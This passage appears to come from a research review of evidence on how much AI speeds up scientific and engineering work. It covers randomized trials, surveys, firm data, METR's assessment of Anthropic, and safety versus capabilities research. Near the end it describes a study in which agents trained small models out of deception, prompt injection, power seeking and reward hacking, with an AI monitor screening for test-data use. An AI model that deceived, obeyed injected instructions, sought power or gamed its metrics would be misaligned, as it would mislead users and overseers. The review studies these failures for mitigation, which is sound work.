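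Replacing tasks fixes this but breaks the comparison with earlier models, unless the old and new tasks overlap. The organisers could add new tasks while the old ones are still informative, and run both sets with the same pair of models at least once. If the two sets give similar speedups, switching to the new one is fairly safe. If the old tasks give a speedup of 1.5 and the new ones 3, the difference comes from the tasks rather than a better model, and the organisers should report the two series separately.

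## Trials with scientists and laboratory work

METR could score its fine-tuning task at any point by timing the script. Most scientific work has no such score, so trials with scientists have used other endpoints, only some of which measure speed. These include whether a team reproduces a published result, how far a novice gets in a laboratory, and how often authors revise a paper.

### Reproducing published results

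Reproducing a paper's results means running its original code on the same data and checking that the numbers match. This is fairly easy to time because, unlike most parts of research, it has a clear end.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, report an experiment with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, at seven one-day events in 2024. They randomly formed 103 teams, mostly of three people, and randomly assigned each to one of three arms. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, the code or the data themselves.

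Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks, which test whether a finding holds under different analytical choices.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
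| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The average times give AI-assisted teams a speedup of 82/93 = 0.88, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.51). The times appear to cover only teams that succeeded. If so, the AI-led average of 180 minutes understates how long those teams needed, because it leaves out the 22 of 35 that never reproduced the results. Almost every team without AI reproduced the results, so the success rates could not have shown much benefit from AI. The organisers had chosen results that they could already reproduce with small changes, such as correcting file paths.

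The human-only and AI-assisted teams differed most clearly in how many major errors they found, meaning errors that could affect a paper's claims. After adjusting for differences such as team size and skill, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than human-only teams (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7 fewer). They suggest that people may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT, or that good programmers tried harder without AI. In focus groups the next year, AI-assisted participants said AI had sped up their work, although the recorded times show no gain. Developers in METR's trial also wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

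The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models, and a smaller trial with a newer model had a different result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five of the paper's own authors tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social science papers. Each person attempted ten papers, with five randomly assigned to be done by hand and five with a coding agent running on GPT-5.4. No one worked on a paper they had seen while helping with selection. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it.

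The measured speedup probably understates the time saved. Five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit, and no session with AI did. If those five had each needed six hours, the speedup would have been about 2.4. Session length also includes time when only the agent was working. In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it, so the speedup in active human time may have been much larger.

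Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers to compare the reproductions with, so they could not tell whether the faster sessions were as accurate. The participants also knew which arm they were in and were studying the benefits of agents, which may have affected how hard they worked by hand.

Better models probably explain much of the difference between the two trials, but the work differed too. ChatGPT in 2024 could run only Python by itself, while the social science teams worked in R or Stata. Nadgir and colleagues' agent could install software, run the code and fix what broke. In every session, participants found it useful for setting up the software. Their trial also did not require proof that the chosen papers' results could be reproduced, so there were probably more technical problems for an agent to solve.

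### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating biology experts on written tests. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would help beginners do laboratory work.

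The trial's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 had access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

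The main endpoint was completing three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

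When completion is the endpoint, someone who fails at the last step counts the same as someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how many people in each arm completed each step. The AI arm was ahead at 21 steps, all except the final step of assembling the DNA. The results for these steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps.

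An *ordinal regression* avoids this problem by modelling how far each person gets through an ordered series of steps, so it uses information from all the participants instead of only the nine who finished. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This suggests that AI helped people start tasks and make progress, but it doesn't show that they would have finished with more time. For example, participants with AI were quicker to request materials for the DNA task, but no better at requesting the right ones.

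The largest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059). Participants with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, if those who never succeeded are counted as taking the whole study. This difference is in calendar time and can't be converted into a speedup on the task itself, because participants could work on several tasks at once.

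After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled successes across all the tasks. They estimate that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the evidence is weak.

The benefit can be much larger when the work is on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The ratios from the computer and laboratory trials are not directly comparable, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success in a laboratory. But part of the difference in benefit may come from skills that are hard to teach in text,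 such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In the laboratory trial, participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Neither study shows how much AI helps a working scientist. Experienced biologists might gain less from AI because they already know how to grow cells, or more because they would notice more of its mistakes.

### Carrying out ideas from people and from AI

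AI can also suggest what to research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether ideas from AI led to good research when people carried them out. They used ideas for research on language models that an earlier study had collected from human experts and from a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forty-three researchers chose topics they were willing to work on, and each received a random idea from those topics without being told its source. Nineteen carried out a human idea and 24 an AI idea.

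The participants spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers rated the papers and code. Neither the participants nor the reviewers knew the source of the ideas. An earlier study had collected ratings of the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

| Rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
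|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

AI ideas started ahead of human ideas on every rating and ended behind on all of them. There is strong evidence that their ratings fell further than those of human ideas (p = 0.004 for the overall rating), but weaker evidence that they ended up worse. The human ideas' final lead in the overall rating is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation. But four or five people reviewed each project, so this method counts one bad project several times. When each project counts once, the lead could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

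The reviewers also noticed more problems once they had results to examine. Ratings from before and after they saw the results were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the early ratings poorly predicted which projects would turn out well. In a trial that stopped at the idea stage, AI would have appeared to produce better research ideas.

Twenty-three of the 66 people who started did not finish. Si and colleagues say that 22 left for personal reasons and one had an idea too vague to carry out. If some left because their idea was going badly, the remaining projects would look better than they should, and this bias might differ between the arms.

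The trial doesn't measure a speedup either. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ones, but these were different projects, so the gap could reflect simpler ideas rather than faster work. Six of the 43 projects were about safety, too few to draw conclusions about that field.

Measuring quality this way is expensive, mainly because participants must be paid to do the research. At the rates they received, their pay came to about $114,000, compared with about $9,000 for the reviews.

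### Feedback on 31,020 preprints

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran a much larger trial by randomizing papers instead of people. They collected papers that researchers posted on the preprint site arXiv in the first half of 2024. Within each of 150 fields, they randomly chose about half of the papers and emailed their authors a link to AI-generated feedback, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. They sent nothing to the other papers' authors.

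The analysis covers 31,020 papers and excludes another 3,320 whose authors had posted a new version before the researchers sent any feedback. The feedback could not have caused those revisions, so excluding these papers does not undo the randomization.

In the month after the emails, authors posted an average of 0.044 new versions per paper with feedback and 0.039 without, a relative increase of 12.55%. The absolute difference of 0.005 versions per paper amounts to about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 80 in the whole feedback arm. It is small mainly because few authors revise a paper in any given month. Both the relative and absolute figures are intention-to-treat effects, so authors who never opened the email dilute them.

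A revision is a weak sign of scientific progress. A new version counts as one revision whether it corrects a proof or a misspelled name. An author might also use good advice in her next paper without revising this one. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions and found little difference between the arms in surface edits. Authors in the feedback arm seemed to make more substantive changes, but this analysis was exploratory and showed only a tendency.

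The email may also have caused some of the revisions by reminding authors about their papers. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but thought people might dismiss it as spam. They argue that a reminder is unlikely to explain the whole effect, partly because authors who received feedback later used more AI in their own writing. Among those who had used little AI before, a detection tool estimated that AI had written or modified 15.0% of the text in later abstracts, compared with 14.2% in the control group. This supports their argument only modestly, because an email about AI feedback could have made people more interested in AI without helping their research.

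Revisions increased by 19.9% for papers whose authors all worked in countries where English is not an official language, and barely increased for other papers. Early-career authors also seemed to respond more. These differences are plausible, since such authors may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments, but the trial provides better evidence for the average effect than for the effect on any one group.

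### A two-year trial with economists

A trial lasting a day or a month is too short to show whether AI helps people finish more research. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) registered a trial that will last 24 to 26 months. They plan to recruit 128 people, mainly PhD students and junior female economists, and randomly give half of them a set of AI tools that give detailed, structured feedback on papers. The control group will get feedback from a general-purpose AI model. The main outcomes are changes in the number of papers submitted and published, and in satisfaction with job and work-life balance.

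Because both groups have AI, the trial will measure what the specialized tools add to a general model. General models will probably improve a lot before the trial ends in 2028, so the baseline will keep changing. The control group will get the specialized tools after the trial, which gives its members less reason to seek access early or drop out.

The trial is too small to detect modest gains reliably. With 128 people, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If, for example, economists in the control group submit an average of two papers during the trial, with a standard deviation of 1.5, that difference is 0.75 papers, an increase of 38%. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla calculate that detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or 15% in this example, would take 786 people.

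Counting papers is closer to the purpose of research than counting revisions, but a researcher could still raise the count by dividing one project into two papers or submitting work before it is ready. Publications provide some check on quality, but the registered definition includes working papers, which authors can release without journal acceptance. Peer review in economics can also take years, so some of the benefit may come too late for the trial to record.

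One well-known set of figures on scientists' productivity comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper about AI and materials scientists. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its research (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). The paper's figures are therefore not evidence for or against a benefit from AI.

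### Speed, quality and activity

| Trial | Endpoints | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nadgir and colleagues | Length of a session | Speed |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Reproduction, minutes taken, errors found, robustness checks | Speed and quality |
| Hong and colleagues | Tasks completed, steps reached, days until success | Success against a fixed standard, and some evidence on speed |
| Si and colleagues | Blind ratings of finished projects | Quality |
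| Wang and colleagues | New versions within a month | Activity |
| Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla | Papers submitted and published, satisfaction | Mostly activity, and well-being |

Nadgir and colleagues' trial is the only one that found a clear speedup. It is recent and compares AI with unaided work, but it had just five participants and tested only reproducing papers, where someone else has already chosen the question and written the code. Reproducing a paper twice as fast with AI is little evidence of how quickly people could decide what to study or work out why an experiment failed.

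The trial by Brodeur and colleagues illustrates why speed and quality need to be measured together. AI-assisted teams had almost the same reproduction rates and times as teams without AI, but they found fewer than half as many major errors. The faster sessions with GPT-5.4 may have involved a similar loss of quality, or the agent may have made the work more accurate as well as faster. Finding out would require papers with known errors, like the ones that Brodeur and colleagues used.

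## Surveys, work records and company assessments

Most trials have covered short tasks, and METR's repeat trial missed many of the developers who rely on AI most. Surveys, work records and assessments of whole companies can include those developers and cover months of ordinary work. But nobody randomly assigned access to AI in these cases, so someone has to estimate what would have happened without it.

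### What workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. One question asked about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would take without AI. Three others asked about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable":

- How many months would you have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
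- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure because of task substitution, and was surprised that the gap was not larger.

The answers on value were inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say they would have produced half the value in one month, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people lose time coordinating, but found no clear sign of this. Respondents were probably giving rough impressions that changed with the wording.

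METR has several reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their speedup. METR also examined the claims of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more claims and could not judge another two. The seventh person seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may contain too many people with strong views on AI.

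The survey and the trials give different estimates of the benefit. The median respondent, looking back at March 2025, estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3 times. Developers in METR's first trial believed something similar at the time, but their measured speedup was 0.84 times, a slowdown. The 1.3 estimate may still be right for the survey respondents, who were different people and were asked about value rather than speed. If respondents in 2026 overestimated by the same factor as those developers, about 1.5, the true gain would be between 0.9 and 1.3 times. This correction may be too large, because Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to inexperience with AI, and the survey respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average.

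The survey and METR's trials agree more closely on the change over time. Respondents' estimates rose by a factor of 1.5, from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026. The raw speedup in METR's trials rose by about the same factor, from 0.84 for the original developers to 1.22 for those who returned. An error that stays constant would cancel out of such a comparison. But respondents gave both estimates in one sitting, and may have assumed that better tools had helped them more.

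Companies' own surveys have often been much smaller. Anthropic's surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR suggested asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be better able to compare work done with and without AI.

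### Work records from 718 firms

Work records don't depend on anyone's memory. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data included code changes, task lists and calendars, and came from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work.

Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of AI using *staggered difference-in-differences*, which relies on firms having adopted it at different times. Suppose two firms each complete 100 pull requests a week. The first starts using a coding agent in January and reaches 125 by spring. The second, still without an agent, reaches 105. Its increase of 5 estimates how much the first firm's output would have grown without the agent, so the agent's estimated effect is 25 − 5 = 20 pull requests a week. When the second firm adopts an agent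 in the summer, it is compared with firms that still have none. Repeating this comparison across hundreds of firms removes the influence of anything that affects them all at once, such as a holiday or a recession.

The method assumes that adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend on how long legal approval, security checks and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. This is plausible, but some firms may buy agents as part of a wider push to ship more software. The estimated effect of the agents would then include the effect of the whole push.

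| Change after a firm adopts | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small, could be zero | Small, could be zero |

All three coding increases for agents are statistically significant, but for assistants only the increase in commits is. The 5% rise in pull requests may be compatible with the 26% rise that Cui and colleagues found in their company trials, because the two studies estimate different effects. Cui and colleagues estimated the effect on developers who took up the assistant. Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that adopted one, including people who never opened it, which is closer to an intention-to-treat effect.

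Finished output grew less than coding did. Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting completed projects and tasks whose code went into use. For agents, their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether firms were finishing the same number of tasks but larger ones, they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no sign that the average task had grown.

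Code review seems to have been the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A large increase in new code alone could explain the longer reviews. The extra revisions suggest that the code also needed more correction, although reviewers may have become stricter with code they knew came from an agent.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies one company, where the chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company roughly reached the target after ten months. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising with further use to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller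 pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the study is better evidence that AI raised output than of the size of the increase.

Each reviewer at this company handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and people increasingly approved changes without comment, whereas Chen and Stratton found more comments. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, so the average change had not become visibly less reliable by April 2026. But because there were about twice as many changes, developers undid more of them in total. The gain was concentrated in newer code and barely present in old repositories, which fits the slowdown METR measured on mature projects.

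Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that coding activity rose by up to 180% but releases rose by only 30% in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of GitHub developers.

Productivity trials can easily miss a bottleneck in review. METR's first trial, for example, did not count the reviewers' hours. If AI saves an author one hour but adds half an hour to a reviewer's work, a trial that times only the author will overstate the net saving by a factor of two. The same could happen in research, where a colleague has to check whether an experiment supports its conclusion. On the other hand, gains that build up over ten months would not appear in a one-day trial, and may not fully appear in Chen and Stratton's data for firms that adopted agents late.

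### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure how fast a whole AI company is progressing. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

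The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.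 Most of the METR team settled on about twice the earlier pace, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, so using that period as the baseline could make the later increase look larger than it is. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and then continued at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

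Even if the pace has doubled, AI may not have caused all of the increase, and there is no comparison group that did the same work without AI over the same year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, a company now moving at twice its old pace would be moving at 1.2 times that pace without AI. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

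There is good reason to be cautious about the 80%. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress even if AI is not speeding up researchers. METR's estimate excludes this acceleration because its baseline starts at about that time, but another change of method could have a similar effect.

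Tadepalli (2026) makes a different objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, separately from the power used to train the final model. If AI lets them prepare more experiments, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for testing. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this growth in computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI with the progress that came from the extra computing power. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that progress, but the progress is not part of the researchers' speedup.

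METR may well have had good grounds for its conclusion, but outsiders cannot verify it because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers to accelerate.

The index covers only capabilities, so it would not measure any speedup in interpretability work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment.

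### A company's pace and a researcher's speedup

In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, the company's overall pace could have only doubled, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week still has to wait for it to run, and the result may be useless.

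A simple model shows how different the two quantities can be. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that research progress depends on labour and computing power roughly as follows:

change in pace = (change in labour)^0.55 × (change in computing power)^0.45

Here "change" means the factor by which each quantity has grown. If AI doubles what researchers get done and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.55 = 1.46. To double the pace without more computing power, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. If AI caused all of the acceleration at Anthropic by making researchers more productive, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would imply that they became between 1.2 and 6.9 times as productive.

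Kwa estimates the gain in researchers' output from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI has not sped up the rest. In a standard economic model, the researcher's output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83. By Greenblatt's formula, this would raise the company's pace by a factor of 1.77. The gain in output could be closer to a factor of 2 if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

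Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction and gets a much larger number. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
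2. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need a growing speedup to keep up the new pace. Cotra puts the necessary figure today at perhaps 10.

She notes that this is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the agreement is weak support for either figure. Her result depends heavily on the second step, which Tadepalli's objection calls into question. If methods are improving 2.5 times as fast with no extra computing power for experiments, labour must have grown 2.5² = 6.25 times. If that computing power has also doubled relative to its old trend, labour need only have grown 3.1 times. Kwa's estimate is four months older than Cotra's and covers only coding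 agents, which may explain some of the gap.

A company can also speed up without any of its researchers becoming faster, for example by hiring more of them or running agents that need no supervision. So the speedup of 1.8 in METR's pilot does not confirm the similar figure of 1.9 in METR's assessment of Anthropic. The pilot compares two models on a single task, while the assessment compares the company's progress with its own past.

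| Evidence | Estimand | Likeliest bias |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on a set task | Speedup on that task | Too high for ordinary work, because set tasks are short and clearly specified |
| Trial on people's own tasks | Speedup on tasks they are willing to do without AI | Too low, because people hold back the tasks that AI helps most |
| Trial comparing two models | Speedup of the newer model over the older one on the chosen task | Too high for other work, because companies train models on tasks that are easy to score |
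| Survey | Gain in speed or value that people believe they get | Too high, because people overestimate and enthusiasts are more likely to answer |
| Transcripts of AI sessions | Time the same work would have taken by hand, relative to time spent | Too high, because they include work that nobody would have done by hand |
| Work records | Change in output after adopting AI, compared with those yet to adopt it | Probably too high, because firms may adopt AI during a wider push for output |
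| Company assessment | Pace of a company's progress, compared with its earlier pace | Too high as a measure of AI's effect, because other causes also raise the pace |

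## Evidence on AI help with safety research and with ML engineering

No randomized trial appears to have compared how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up ML engineering. METR's pilot on the fine-tuning script came closest, but it had no safety task. The other evidence consists of a forecast, some researchers' guesses about their own work, and tests of AI agents working without people. None of these measures the *ratio of speedups*, the speedup in one kind of work divided by the speedup in the other.

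### The case that capabilities research speeds up first

In January 2026, one forecaster tried to predict the order in which ten areas of AI research will reach a tenfold speedup in progress. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI can speed up more easily, and took a weighted average. Clarity of feedback and dependence on labour rather than computing power have the largest weights, 2.5 each out of a total of 8.6. Reliance on engineering rather than new insight has a weight of 1.5, and task length has a weight of 1.0. Companies' incentives, the risk that AI systems sabotage the work, and the amount of available data share the remaining 1.1.

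| Area | Clear feedback | Engineering, not insight | Labour, not computing power | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software around a model) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training and running efficiency | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Data generation | 6.0 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training methods | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (safety) | 3.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
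| AI control (safety) | 4.4 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability (safety) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Pre-training algorithms | 7.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (safety) | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory (safety) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Four of the five capabilities areas rank above every safety area. The exception is pre-training algorithms, where testing an idea takes a lot of computing power.

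The argument about feedback is the most convincing. An agent trying to speed up a training script finds out whether each change worked, so it can try many overnight and keep the good ones. An agent that proposes an explanation of a model's behaviour gets no comparable signal, so a person has to decide whether the explanation is right.

The numbers combine the forecaster's judgement, after about a week of thought, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The forecaster describes the conclusions as highly uncertain. Because the numbers are ratings, the difference between 7.1 and 5.5 can't be converted into a speedup.

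The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Capabilities research benefits from clearer feedback, but its greater need for computing power roughly cancels that advantage. Companies' incentives and the risk of sabotage account for more than half of the remaining gap.

A productivity trial that timed people's active work would leave out waiting for computers, and incentives and sabotage probably have little direct effect on how long a person takes to do a given task with a given model. Without those three factors, and with the other weights unchanged, the ratings are 7.6 for training efficiency, 5.5 for evaluations and 4.8 for interpretability. If these ratings are roughly right, such a trial would find a larger gap than the forecast implies for the fields as a whole. The forecaster suggested running such experiments repeatedly with researchers in different areas.

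### The case for large gains in safety research

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is by a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, a branch of interpretability that tries to split a network's weights into simpler parts. The researcher used to think that a tenfold speedup in safety research would need AI capable enough to be dangerous, but changed their mind after looking at where the team's time went. The team spent most of its time training toy models with many combinations of settings, studying the graphs to see what was going wrong, adjusting the training method and starting again.

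Agents weren't good enough to design the adjustments, but the author thought many of them could each run a few rounds of the loop while people read a short list of results. The author estimated that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, without better models, could make this research 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. The latest month or two might already have brought a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times.

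Two months later, the author cut the estimate for better tools to between 1.5 and 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, the measures of success were less clear, and more of the work was thinking hard about which variants made sense. The author stood by the higher figure for the earlier work but said that generalizing from it had been a mistake.

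One reader doubted that agents would help this much. The reader agreed that researchers waste far too much time on menial work, but thought this work was hard to automate and expected better infrastructure and cleverer ways of choosing settings to help more.

These are guesses by people who had not timed anything, and developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speedup by a factor of about 1.5. The revision is still useful evidence, because the estimate fell by about half while the team and the research agenda stayed the same. The measured speedup might be twice as large in a trial that used only toy models for its interpretability tasks as in one that used real models. That difference could be as large as any between interpretability and ML engineering.

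AI help with theory might also favour safety. Alignment theory needs almost no computing power, so faster thinking would speed it up fairly directly, while researchers with a new idea for training models would still have to test it on expensive hardware. This advantage depends on AI being able to produce useful theory. A computer can check a proof, but someone has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions describe real AI systems. The forecaster ranked alignment theory last mainly because progress is so hard to recognise.

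### Agents that train models to behave better

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI can do a kind of safety research with no person involved. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour:

- Agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- Saying things the model knows to be false (deception)
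- Making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- Answering confidently when unsure
- Complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks)
- Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output (prompt injection)
- Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage (power seeking)
- Treating people differently because of their demographic group
- Revealing private information
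- Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking)

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

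The score came from three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

Suppose that training raises a model's scores from 0.6 to 0.8, from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.8 to 0.84. If the maximum score is 1, the model has achieved 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined these shares using the geometric mean, which is 0.43, rather than the ordinary average, which is 0.5. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't win by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

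The agents improved the score on all ten failures. Their top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The improvement did not generalize when agents optimized only one benchmark instead of several.

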